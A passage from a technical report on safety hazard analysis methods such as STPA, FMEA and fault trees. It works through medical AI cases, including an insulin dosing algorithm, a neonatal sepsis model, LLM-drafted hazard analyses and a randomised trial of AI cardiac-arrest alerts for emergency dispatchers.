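| Mistimed | The algorithm sets delivery for two hours after the meal | Too little at first, then too much |
| Wrong duration | The pump keeps running after it has delivered the full dose | Too much insulin |

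Leveson and Thomas say that these four types cover every possibility. A dose of the wrong size belongs to the second type because the algorithm gave a command that is unsafe in that context.

They also warn against putting a cause into the description. "The algorithm sets a meal-sized dose because its glucose reading is old" would draw attention to one explanation and away from the others. Analysts list an unsafe control action even if there is a safeguard, such as a low-glucose alarm, because the alarm may fail and the designers would want to prevent the wrong dose even if it worked.

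### Insulin: loss scenarios

Rismani and colleagues trace the 17 actions to seven loss scenarios. Two concern the algorithm: poor design or training, and a badly chosen reward. The other five are inaccurate readings from a faulty sensor, a broken sensor, a sensor that takes readings more or less often than expected, a damaged pump, and a pump that responds wrongly to the algorithm's commands. An FMEA of the device would probably find most of these. The handbook's method calls for more detail, including what information the controller had and why its process model of the patient was wrong. Two examples with invented numbers show what this detail adds.

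In the first case, the glucose reading is out of date. At noon the sensor reports 10 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and then its connection drops. Insulin from an earlier dose is still working, so by 12:40 the true level has fallen to the target of 6. The algorithm still uses the noon reading. It calculates the dose on the basis that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, so it orders (10 − 6) / 2.5 = 1.6 units. This dose lowers the patient's glucose from 6 to 2 mmol/L, which can cause confusion and unconsciousness.

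In the second case, the readings are current and every component works, but the algorithm has a wrong model of the patient. It learned from simulated patients whose glucose falls by 2.5 mmol/L per unit of insulin, but this patient's falls by 5. With glucose at 10, the algorithm again orders 1.6 units, and glucose falls by 8, to 2 mmol/L. Rismani and colleagues describe how such an error could arise during development if the training environment leaves out under-represented groups of patients. These are also the patients the researchers most want to help, and there may be little trial data for simulating them.

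### Turning the scenarios into requirements

Rismani and colleagues stop at the loss scenarios, but the handbook's method leads on to requirements. For the stale reading, the designers need to decide how old a reading can be. In the example, glucose falls by 0.1 mmol/L a minute. If they accept an error of 1 mmol/L, a reading is usable for 10 minutes, which gives this requirement:

- The algorithm must not order extra insulin on the basis of a reading more than 10 minutes old. If readings stop, the pump must return to a background rate that the physician has set, and the device must alert the patient and caregiver.

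A simpler rule would switch the pump off when readings stop. That would prevent the first hazard but cause the second, because the patient would soon have too little insulin.

For the wrong model of the patient, the device could compare the fall in glucose that the algorithm predicted with the fall that the sensor measures, and reduce later doses if the two differ too much. This would detect the problem only after the first overdose, so the patient also needs protection that does not depend on the algorithm's predictions:

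- A fixed limit outside the learned algorithm must cap each dose and the total over several hours. The physician must set the limit for each patient and review it when the patient's condition changes.

A cap of 0.8 units would have left the patient in the example at 6 mmol/L. But it would slow treatment for a patient who is less sensitive to insulin, so a single cap for everyone would be a poor choice. The developer could add a test on simulated patients with a wide range of sensitivities before release.

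These requirements create new control actions, which need the same analysis. A patient may sleep through an alert at night, so the designers would have to decide what the device does when nobody responds.

### Sepsis: when a clinician decides

Late-onset sepsis develops after the first week of life. Its early signs resemble those of other illnesses in newborns, and blood cultures usually turn positive only when the disease is well advanced. Clinicians therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, although these have side effects. The Dutch model estimates the risk of sepsis before a clinician suspects it, so that testing and treatment can start earlier.

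The hazards now include what the physician understands and does:

- the physician misunderstands the model's output;
- the physician wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics;
- the physician diagnoses sepsis too late.

Rismani and colleagues drew two control structures for the same software. In the first, physicians are free to ignore the warnings, so they are above the software and its warnings are feedback to them. In the second, the hospital requires physicians to use the system, so the software is above them and its warnings are control actions that limit what they can decide. A hospital could move from the first structure to the second by changing its policy, without changing the software.

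The analysis found 12 unsafe control actions in ordering a blood culture, diagnosing and prescribing, and issuing a warning. The system can miss a high-risk baby, warn about a healthy one, warn too late, or warn so often that clinicians start ignoring it.

A missed warning can do more harm than having no warning system, because a physician may take the absence of a warning as evidence that the baby is well. Suppose that 1,000 babies have mild signs of illness and 100 of them have sepsis. The model gives a warning for 70 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. It gives no warning for 840 babies, of whom 30 have sepsis, so the risk for a baby without a warning is 3.6 percent instead of 10 percent. This lower risk justifies some reassurance, but if physicians would test a baby at 10 percent risk and not at 3.6 percent, the 30 babies with sepsis now wait for a test they would have had without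 the system.

The absence of a warning is also less reassuring for babies unlike those in the training data. If the model detects only 20 of 100 sepsis cases among them, the risk without a warning is 9 percent, barely lower than before. A physician who knows only the model's average performance would be too confident that these babies don't have sepsis.

The training data can also explain missing warnings. Rismani and colleagues list as a hazard that the data may contain features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. An order for a particular test could be one. A model that learned from such features would score well on past records but might give no warning when the physician has noticed nothing. The physician's lack of suspicion would then be a common cause of both the missed diagnosis and the missing warning.

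The handbook also mentions that a controller may receive no feedback and assume a default value. On a ward, a screen without a warning could mean the model has found a low risk, or that it has received no data since the morning. The display should therefore show the time of the last assessment and make "no warning" look different from "no assessment".

### Where the human check lies

Nobody checks an insulin dose before the pump delivers it. An awake patient or a caregiver may notice the symptoms of low glucose afterwards, in time to treat it with sugar, but a sleeping patient who lives alone has no such protection. The physician and the developer have more authority over the device, but they use it when prescribing or designing, long before a particular dose goes wrong. Protection against a single bad dose therefore has to be mostly automatic, as Bainbridge accepted for plants that fail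 too fast for people to respond. People who review the records can still catch slower problems, such as a patient's growing sensitivity to insulin.

In the sepsis system, the physician decides whether to treat, but this check is stronger against false warnings than against missed cases. A warning gives the physician a reason to examine the baby and order a test, and either may show that the warning was wrong. When the system misses a case, the physician gets no such prompt and will find the sepsis only if the ward examines all babies as carefully as it did before the system was introduced, with or without a warning.

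The model is an additional safeguard if the ward keeps that routine, but it replaces part of the old check if staff start to examine only the babies it flags. Making its use compulsory could weaken the check further, because a physician who notices an error may no longer have the authority to disregard the model.

### What PHASE changes for AI

Rismani and colleagues turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). It keeps the four steps and adapts each of them:

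- **Losses:** Analysts consider harms such as lost privacy, injustice and reduced autonomy, as well as injury and poor performance.
- **Control structure:** The boundary goes around the processes of developing and using a model, because developers can choose data and designs but have limited control over what the model learns. A component can be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another.
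- **Unsafe control actions:** Analysts look for malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of coordination between teams.
- **Loss scenarios:** Analysts ask whether retraining, updates or new uses have changed what the model does faster than the safeguards around it.

Some of this is more a change of emphasis than a new method. The handbook already lets analysts consider any loss that matters to the people involved, including the leak of sensitive information, and it lists control algorithms that become inadequate over time as a cause of unsafe commands. The idea that a component's role can shift is the more useful addition. In the sepsis case, it led the analysts to examine a hospital policy that a test of the model's accuracy would have missed.

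A third case, on text-to-image software, shows why the guideline covers coordination. The analysis of how companies prepare training data found 22 unsafe control actions. In several, the team responsible for ethical requirements delivered them too late or not at all, and the product team went ahead with default filters.

The study shows that analysts can apply STPA to AI, but provides little evidence about how well the results predict harm. One researcher led all three analyses, and her co-authors and outside experts reviewed the results. Neither medical system was in clinical use, so there were no incidents to compare with the hazards. For the sepsis case, she relied mainly on a published article and conversations with people who had built the model. To keep it simple, the clinical diagram leaves out nurses and parents, who are often the first to see that a baby looks unwell. Rismani and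 colleagues acknowledge that three cases cannot represent all of AI, and that a method based on control and feedback fits shared decisions poorly.

### Design rules for doctors working with AI

Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, used STPA to design the screen on which a doctor sees an AI's diagnosis. They excluded failures of the data and the algorithm, and studied how a clinician might misuse or misunderstand the output. From 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios, they derived six design rules:

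1. Make explanations clear and clinically relevant.
2. Show whether the system is still working and how confident it is.
3. Let clinicians ask for further explanation.
4. Encourage clinicians to examine the evidence before accepting or dismissing a diagnosis.
5. Keep explanations consistent, and point out where they disagree.
6. Avoid overloading clinicians with information.

Each rule traces back to particular unsafe control actions. The fourth, for example, addresses clinicians who do not verify the AI's diagnosis and those who ignore it. But the hazards at the start of the analysis are less precise than the handbook recommends. The first is that the clinician "relies too heavily" on the system. Leveson and Thomas would treat this as a possible cause of a hazard such as a patient with skin cancer going untreated. The corresponding constraint is that clinicians must not rely too heavily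 on the system, which a designer cannot test without knowing what level of reliance is too high.

Hagiwara and colleagues tested the rules without clinicians. They ran an image classifier on 40 pictures of moles and melanomas and compared methods that explain its decisions, reasoning that disagreement between explanations could warn a doctor to look more closely. Two methods that highlight the influential parts of an image had an average overlap of only 0.13, where 1 means they highlight the same area. Two methods that score recognisable visual features agreed better, with an average similarity of 0.70.

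Hagiwara and colleagues treat overlap scores of 0.4 or less as low agreement. Given the average overlap of 0.13 and the small variance they report, at least four fifths of the images must have scored below 0.4. A warning based on this threshold would appear for most patients, and doctors would probably learn to ignore it. In the example meant to show the warning's value, the classifier labels an unusual mole a melanoma with high confidence, and an overlap of 0.363, nearly three times the average, prompts the doctor to check.

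Hagiwara and colleagues do not report whether the classifier makes more mistakes when the explanations disagree, which would be a more useful test. They acknowledge that explanations can agree on a wrong diagnosis and disagree about a correct one, and they plan studies with clinicians. Until those studies are done, the six rules are reasonable proposals without evidence that they improve doctors' decisions.

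### Objections to STPA

STPA, like STAMP, gives no probabilities for ranking its findings, which is one objection to it. Leveson and Thomas reply that failure-rate calculations assume random failures, and that software and people do not fail randomly. Analysts use STPA to look for the worst case, and they can rank its findings by how serious the resulting losses would be.

The reply is convincing for a design flaw that nobody has noticed, since any figure for it would be a guess, but less so for errors that people can count. The radiotherapy studies measured how often physicists missed planted errors, and a hospital could measure how often a sepsis model misses a case. Ranking by loss also helps little with the insulin device, because both hazards can lead to all four losses. A department can use STPA to find the scenarios and add measured rates where it has them.

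A second objection is that the results depend on how the analyst draws the control structure. Leveson and Thomas answer that mistakes about who controls whom usually matter little, because the next step examines feedback as well. In the insulin analysis, for example, Rismani and colleagues treat monitoring by the glucose sensor as a control action, while the handbook would class the readings as feedback. Either way, an analyst would ask what happens if the readings are late or wrong.

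Leaving something out is more serious than mislabelling it. An analyst who omits the nurse from the sepsis diagram will not ask what happens when the nurse sees a sick baby and the screen shows no warning. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds work on a system and compare their lists. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply STPA to general-purpose AI agents that write code inside the companies developing them. They accept that different analysts would draw different structures, but argue that the method lets others inspect those choices. An outsider who knows the ward can see that the nurse is missing if the hospital shows them the diagram.

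STPA can also take a lot of work. Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, worked with a hospital to apply it to a radiotherapy machine that adjusts its beam as the tumour moves. They identified 108 unsafe control actions and 595 causal scenarios from 21 control actions. Spending ten minutes on each scenario would take about 100 hours, not counting the time needed to design remedies.

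The team shortened the list by asking clinical staff to rate how interesting each scenario was, from 1 to 10. A scenario was interesting if existing checks did not cover it, if it was new or specific to the machine's tracking system, or if it was hard to prevent. This left 61 scenarios for further analysis, and the remedies included better reference documents and systematic tests of the tracking settings. The ratings were a practical way to find gaps, but they did not directly measure risk. A scenario could drop off the list because two existing checks covered it, even if both checks could fail on the same busy afternoon.

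Leveson and Thomas report that STPA cost much less than older methods in comparisons, and they advise analysts to begin with a simple diagram while the design is still easy to change. In the study by Rismani and colleagues, the lead author needed 10 to 12 hours for each part of the image-generator case, after she had gathered the information. Most hospitals could spare that much time, but it covered only a first analysis of a small diagram by someone who already knew the method. In Hindmarsh and colleagues' study, four medical physicists with experience of hazard analysis worked alongside the clinical team. A small hospital buying an AI tool is unlikely to have such specialists.

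## Experiments that compare hazard analysis methods

Few hospitals would choose STPA over a cheaper FMEA or fault tree unless it found dangers that the other methods miss. Researchers have compared the methods in a classroom, in nuclear plants and in radiotherapy departments. STPA tends to produce longer lists of dangers, with more detail about how people and software interact, but there is much less evidence that the longer lists prevent accidents.

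### A classroom experiment

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested all three methods on 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, whom they divided at random into three groups of seven. The groups wrote safety requirements for the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used every method once, each on a different system. The students had two hours of training before each two-hour session, and most had little experience of safety analysis.

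| Average per session | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements listed | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA took the longest, but by a rough calculation from these averages, it produced about 10 percent more requirements per minute than FMEA. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

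The shares in the first row add up to 100 percent, so they are shares of everything the groups wrote down. A requirement listed by two groups was apparently counted twice, and nobody compared the lists with a known set of dangers. STPA may have done well partly because it led students to split one requirement into several. Counting types of requirement avoids this problem, but by that measure STPA leads FMEA by only seven percentage points, based on three sessions of each method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also based some of the types on Leveson's classification of control flaws, which could favour her method, STPA.

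### Two nuclear systems

In a harder test, analysts look for a flaw that has already caused trouble but that they don't know about. Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the STPA handbook, presented a blind test of this kind to the US nuclear regulator in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*. The test concerned a pump that sends water into a reactor in an emergency. Steam drives the pump's turbine, and a controller regulates the turbine's speed by adjusting a valve. The system had malfunctioned in service although no component had failed.

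The STPA identified an unsafe control action that matched the problem, in which the controller opens the valve further when the turbine is already spinning too fast. One possible cause was a signal that switched the controller on too late or before the steam supply had opened.

Thomas gives no results for other methods, so the test shows that STPA can find such a flaw but not that FMEA would have missed it. He also lists more than a dozen possible causes for that one command. A long list is likely to include the true cause, just as the physicist caught every wrong margin by objecting to 18 of 20 radiotherapy plans. To judge the result, an engineer would need to know how many scenarios the whole analysis produced and whether anyone would have acted on the right one.

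*Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) compares STPA with earlier analyses of a backup system at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. Spent fuel gives off heat, so the plant keeps it in a pool of water. If the normal cooling fails and the water boils away, the backup system can refill the pool. The plant already had a fault tree for this system, based on an FMEA of 27 components with 40 failure modes and a separate study that identified four operator errors. Koivisto's STPA found all 40 failure modes and scenarios similar to the four operator errors.

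STPA described the human errors more fully than the existing model, which had a single probability for operators failing to recognise that they needed the system or failing to operate it. The STPA scenarios explained how such errors could happen. For example, wrong instructions might lead an operator to connect the pump to an emergency tank that was already empty. Koivisto nevertheless concluded that STPA seemed to offer "little benefit compared to the added analysis time".

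This verdict may not apply to AI services. The Loviisa system has no automatic control. Staff set the valves and start the pump themselves, so STPA had little chance to reveal software problems. The plant's FMEA also existed before Koivisto began. The match would be stronger evidence if someone who had never seen the FMEA had done the STPA.

### Radiotherapy

The *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, of which three quarters used FMEA and six used STPA. Only one, by Pawlicki, Leveson and colleagues in 2016, applied both methods to the same treatment. The FMEA produced 132 failure modes, and the STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions with 472 causal scenarios. These totals count different things, since one failure mode can have several causes. Koivisto adds that the number of scenarios in an STPA depends heavily on how far the analyst groups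 similar causes.

More recent studies have applied STPA to adaptive radiotherapy, which adjusts a treatment plan to the day's scan or to the patient's movement. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) examined a hospital where software makes a new plan during the treatment session. It identified 496 unsafe control actions, mostly in the interaction between staff and software. The most common causes were distraction or forgotten steps (20 percent), rushing (17 percent) and poor training (16 percent).

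Many of the problems arose where staff had to move information between products from different manufacturers. For example, a therapist might forget to enter a patient's positioning instructions in the treatment system. Delays were the most common consequence. They can also affect safety, because the patient's organs may move so much during the delay that the new plan no longer fits.

Hindmarsh and colleagues found similar problems with the machine that adjusts its beam to a moving tumour. A therapist might assume that the default tracking settings suited every patient, or a co-worker might record the right settings in the wrong place. Existing practice dealt with many of the 595 scenarios. Hindmarsh and colleagues estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 hours for a similar analysis.

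Neither study can show what FMEA would have missed, because neither included an FMEA of the same set-up. Foote and colleagues note that earlier FMEAs of the same treatment machine had also identified the risk that staff might not review every part of a plan. STPA added more detail about why people make such mistakes and where information gets lost between systems.

Foote and colleagues could not measure whether their changes reduced errors. They report that in more than 600 treatment sessions, staff saw no unsafe control action that was missing from their list. A German team that had used FMEA on the same type of machine found after a year that it had overlooked several failures. But Foote and colleagues kept revising their analysis during the first year of treatment, so they could add problems as they came up.

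The systematic review found that many studies did not clearly report what effect the analysis had. Most of the recommendations added work. Sixty-two percent of the studies recommended new or changed procedures and 54 percent recommended extra checks, but very few proposed redesigning the process to remove a source of error. None discussed dropping a safeguard against a low-ranked failure. A thorough hazard analysis could therefore leave a department's staff busier, which would be a problem if rushing is a leading cause of error.

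### What a fair test would need

STPA's developers were involved in two of these comparisons, the nuclear blind test and the radiotherapy study by Pawlicki and colleagues. They know the method unusually well and have an interest in its success, though that does not make the results wrong. Most of the studies also count scenarios without weighting them by the harm they could cause.

A fair test would randomly assign several teams to each method, give them equal training and time, and have them all analyse the same system. With only one team per method, a difference in results could reflect the teams' skill rather than the methods. The system would have flaws planted by engineers or a history of real incidents, neither of which the analysts would know about. Assessors who did not know which method each team had used would count the false leads and the known dangers it found, giving more weight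 to the deadliest dangers.

Showing that a method reduces accidents would be harder. Suppose a serious error occurs in one treatment in 1,000 and a better analysis halves the rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 treatments in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Foote and colleagues' 600 sessions would include less than one such error on average. A smaller trial could count near misses, which are more common, as long as staff in both groups reported them equally well.

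### Combining STPA with fault trees

STPA can find unsafe commands that occur even when no part is broken, but it does not show how many other things must go wrong before someone gets hurt. A fault tree shows this, but only for events the analyst has thought of. *HAZCADS* (Clark and Williams, 2019) describes a method that combines the two. Sandia National Laboratories and the Electric Power Research Institute developed it for nuclear plants that were replacing older controls with digital ones.

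Analysts use STPA to find the unsafe control actions, then add these to a fault tree of the plant alongside ordinary failures such as a stuck valve. From the tree they work out the cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that would cause the loss. A cut set with only one event is a single point of failure. Analysts do not have to invent a failure rate for software, because they can compare the results with and without an unsafe control action, much as Birnbaum's measure does for a safeguard.

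In the insulin device, the combination could reveal a common cause of failure. An STPA identifies that the algorithm may order too much insulin if the sensor loses its connection. The fault tree would put this wrong dose and a failed low-glucose alarm under an AND gate, because the alarm is meant to protect the patient. But if the alarm uses the same sensor, the lost connection causes both events and is a cut set by itself. In Clark and Williams's own example, a system that supplies water to steam generators, the method identified several common causes that could affect two controllers at once.

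Clark and Williams report that HAZCADS had always found the root cause when engineers applied it to plant systems with known faults. They make this claim under the heading "Sales Pitch" and do not say how many systems were involved, so it has the same weakness as Thomas's blind test.

### Language models that draft the analysis

Hazard analysis takes so much expert time that engineers have tried giving parts of it to large language models. Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT for possible causes of hazards in three versions of a simple system. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that 64 percent of those responses contained something useful. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for an STPA of automatic emergency braking and found it too unreliable to use without human intervention, though they thought it might outperform experts if people designed the process carefully.

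*Using ChatGPT for STPA (2024)*, a workshop presentation, describes a less successful attempt, in which a user uploaded the STPA handbook and asked ChatGPT for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. ChatGPT replied with component faults, such as a temperature control malfunction, and none of its answers met the handbook's definition of a hazard. Siddique cites a study in which about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 drafted needed correction. He also cites a test of four models on HAZOP, a method that applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each step of a process. Only 19 to 37 percent of the models' scenarios were valid.

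These early results say little about newer models. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, used four somewhat later or comparable models to look for failures of the Radiation Planning Assistant that two earlier FMEAs had missed. The models proposed 190 failure modes. The team removed 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones. Only three of these had a risk priority number above 125 when experts scored them:

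- users skip the quality checks because they think the software has already done them (360);
- staff assume that a colleague is responsible for validation (256);
- nobody has the job of checking the outlines (192).

All three describe a human check that is documented but not carried out in practice. Two groups of users in South Africa found them plausible, though both said their own clinics had clear rules about who checks what. The first resembles a failure from an earlier FMEA, where staff omitted a necessary check, but Nair and colleagues count it as new because the cause is different. They had no comparison group, so another meeting of experts might have found the same three.

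The models were poor at ranking the failures. They agreed with the experts on which of two failures was riskier only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A less serious problem is that their average risk priority number was 110, against the experts' 36. Part of this gap may be because the team kept the highest of the models' scores when it merged duplicates.

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in nine newer models, including GPT-5.5. They compared the models' answers with certified engineers' hazard assessments of unexpected acceleration in cars. The models usually identified the people at risk correctly, but the best average score for matching the engineers' account of how the accident would unfold was 0.2 out of 1. The best score for the overall risk class was 0.26 out of 1, on a measure that counts rare classes as much as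 common ones.

The models did worst at judging whether a driver could avoid the harm, which is a judgement about how strong a human check is. A few simple rules based on distance and whether a driver was present beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the overall risk class less reliable. They then classed 41 percent of the cases that needed special safety measures as needing none, up from 15 percent.

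### The competence shadow

Errors that an expert can see and correct may not be the main danger. Siddique argues that an AI's draft narrows what the human analyst looks for, an effect he calls the competence shadow. He describes four causes:

- the draft sets the categories in which the analyst thinks;
- checking the listed hazards takes time away from searching for others;
- analysts doubt a hazard that they found and the AI did not;
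- managers shorten the schedule because the AI works so fast.

In his model, the AI finds a share *a* of all hazards, and an analyst working alone finds a share *h*. If the analyst starts from the AI's draft and keeps only a fraction *s* of the normal ability to find what is missing, together they find

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h*

Siddique sets *a* at 65 percent and *h* at 85 percent. He multiplies his estimates for the four causes, 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, to get an *s* of about 0.1. The result is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1 × 0.85, or 68 percent, which is much worse than the analyst alone. He compares this with other ways of working:

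| Way of working | Analysts | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 1 | 85% |
| AI drafts, analyst reviews | 1 | 68% |
| Analysts and AI work separately, then combine lists | 3 | 88% |
| Analyst does the analysis, AI handles formatting and paperwork | 1 | 84% |
| Analyst finishes a list, then AI looks for gaps | 1 | 90% |

Siddique calculated these percentages from values that he calls illustrative and says nobody has measured in safety engineering. The comparison between 68 and 88 percent is also uneven, because the first figure is for one analyst and the second is for three. With three analysts in both cases, his formulas give 73 and 88 percent, so working separately still does much better.

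The prediction that an AI draft does harm depends on the analyst being clearly better than the AI. Siddique's formula implies that a draft does no harm if the AI finds at least 84 percent of hazards, not 74 percent as he states. If the analyst found only 65 percent, the same as the AI, starting from the draft would raise the total slightly, to 67 percent. An unaided score of 85 percent for the analyst may be too high, since the hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues studied had not listed the type of failure behind seven of 22 reported incidents.

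The model also assumes that an analyst who spends 30 percent of the time searching keeps 30 percent of the ability to find new hazards. This assumption accounts for most of the predicted loss, and it is probably too pessimistic if people find the most obvious hazards early in a search.

The evidence behind the theory comes from other kinds of work. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on a task beyond the AI's abilities. Shi and colleagues found that when raters could see the AI's answers, they made more errors on the items it got wrong. Both results make a competence shadow plausible, but neither shows how large it would be among engineers looking for hazards. Siddique calls for controlled studies in which engineers do the same analysis under each way of working.

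Until then, it seems sensible for analysts to finish their own list before they see the AI's. Nair and colleagues worked in roughly this order, since the experts' FMEAs already existed and the experts did not look at the models' scores when assigning their own. This order adds little time if the department would have done its own analysis anyway. But it saves much less time than letting the AI write the first draft, which is the main attraction for a small hospital.

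*Who Analyses the Analyser? (2026)* proposes applying STPA to the AI tool itself. The hazards include an unrecorded request to the model, a false system description that steers the analysis, and a report released before its errors are resolved. Better records and software controls can prevent these. Addressing the competence shadow would require adding another unsafe control action, in which the analyst approves the tool's list without having searched for what it leaves out. A suitable requirement would be that the tool shows its draft only after the analyst has submitted their own.

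## AI alerts to emergency call dispatchers

An analyst can easily enter a warning in a fault tree as a safeguard without asking whether anyone acts on it. In an unusually direct test of what alerts change, researchers in Copenhagen showed emergency dispatchers an AI system's alerts for a random half of suspected cardiac arrests and hid them for the other half.

### What a dispatcher does

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood and the person collapses. The dispatcher, who usually has only the caller's description, asks where the patient is and whether they are awake and breathing normally. If the answers suggest an arrest, the dispatcher sends an ambulance, explains how to do chest compressions (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR), and tells the caller to fetch a defibrillator if one is nearby. In Copenhagen, according to *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework*,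 a medical dispatcher assesses the patient and advises the caller while a technical dispatcher sends the vehicles.

Dispatchers have to recognise a cardiac arrest during the call because the caller may be the only person who can help for several minutes. In the United States and Canada, the typical paramedic response time is about seven minutes even in well-organised cities, according to *Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial*. Fewer than 10 percent of patients survive to leave hospital, and early CPR and defibrillation can double or triple the odds. Yet dispatchers fail to recognise up to a quarter of arrests during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*.

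Breathing is a common source of confusion. Some patients gasp for a while after their heart has stopped, and a caller who sees this may truthfully answer that the patient is breathing. Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025), in *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, studied the words callers use to describe patients' breathing.

### The Copenhagen trial

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that transcribed emergency calls as they happened. Every second, it calculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. If the probability passed a fixed threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, the protocol was to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle at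 once. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks' training in handling calls.

Between September 2018 and December 2019, the software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847. The researchers randomised 5,242 of these, showing the alert in 2,581 and hiding it in 2,661. They then excluded 4,588 calls, mostly because the national register showed no cardiac arrest. They also left out calls in which someone had already started CPR, since nobody needed to recognise those arrests. That left 654 arrests to compare:

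| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of the differences was statistically significant (*p* = 0.15 for recognition). Yet the software flagged 85.0 percent of the 1,110 confirmed arrests among all the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent. It also raised more false alarms, and only 17.8 percent of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8 percent of the dispatchers' suspicions.

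The trial's result for recognition is inconclusive. A rough 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the counts, runs from 1.6 percentage points worse with alerts to 6.8 points better. Dispatchers who saw no alert missed only 9.5 percent of these arrests, so this range is consistent with alerts preventing most of the misses or none. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a 10-point improvement, but even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points. They would have needed about 460 arrests in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of the misses.

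The evidence on speed is stronger. The software flagged arrests about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised them, so acting on every alert immediately would have saved about 20 seconds. A similar rough interval for the actual difference runs from 14 seconds faster to 16 seconds slower, which excludes a saving that large.

### Why the alerts changed so little

Late alerts are a poor explanation, since the average alert came before dispatchers recognised the cardiac arrest. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, and those whose alert was hidden recognised it 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. They seem to have carried on with their questions at nearly the same pace either way. In 22 calls, dispatchers were shown an alert but never recognised the arrest, which is the opposite of automation bias.

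Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, suggests that dispatchers distrusted the alerts because, without reasons, they could not tell whether an alert was right. She also mentions poor training and the false alarms, and acknowledges that no empirical study has investigated why dispatchers did not follow the alerts. The trial cannot show whether the lack of reasons mattered, because none of its alerts gave any. An explanation would also take time to read, and the software's lead was only 20 seconds.

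The data fit the false-alarm explanation better, though they do not prove it. Of the 2,581 alerts shown, 2,122 were false. The whole centre saw only about five alerts a day, too few to overwhelm dispatchers. But even the correct alerts seldom gave dispatchers new information. Judging by the group without alerts, dispatchers would have missed only about 30 of the 318 arrests on their own. So only about one alert in 85 concerned an arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise have missed, and a dispatcher could work for months without seeing such an alert.

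Blomberg and colleagues regret not having trained the dispatchers more. They also point out that the same dispatchers worked in both groups and might have learned from the alerts to recognise cardiac arrests without them, which would hide some of the benefit.

If dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have sent 1,519 more urgent ambulance responses, an increase of 2.7 percent, and recognised 54 more cardiac arrests. That is about 28 extra responses for each additional arrest recognised. Dispatchers might reasonably have ignored so many false alarms if the increase had been much larger. Whether an increase of this size is worthwhile depends on how often the city runs short of ambulances.

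### Counting an alert as a safeguard

For a hazard analysis, an alert is a safeguard only if it changes what someone does, early enough to help the patient. An analyst who had only the two detection rates might reason that dispatchers miss 225 arrests in 1,000 and that the software would catch 85 percent of those, or 191. Working through the steps with the trial's figures gives a much smaller number:

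| Condition | Arrests remaining, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The software is running | 748 |
| It flags the arrest | 635 |
| The dispatcher would have missed the arrest | 60 |
| The alert leads the dispatcher to recognise it | 17 |

The last figure is a best estimate, and the trial was uncertain enough that the true value could be zero. The first row reflects an avoidable fault. The software failed to process a quarter of all calls because the servers were too small. Dispatchers could not tell during a call whether the software was working, so a screen without an alert was ambiguous in the same way as the blank screen in the sepsis example. Better servers would raise the last figure only to about 22.

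Most of the loss is in the third row because the software and the dispatchers tend to miss the same patients, as Hildt notes. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 37 of the 1,110 arrests, but the trial suggests a figure closer to 160. Dispatchers missed about 250 arrests, and if they missed 9.5 percent of those the software flagged, that accounts for only about 90. The other 160 or so must be among the 167 arrests that the software also missed. The calculation is rough because the 9.5 percent comes from a trial that excluded some kinds of call.

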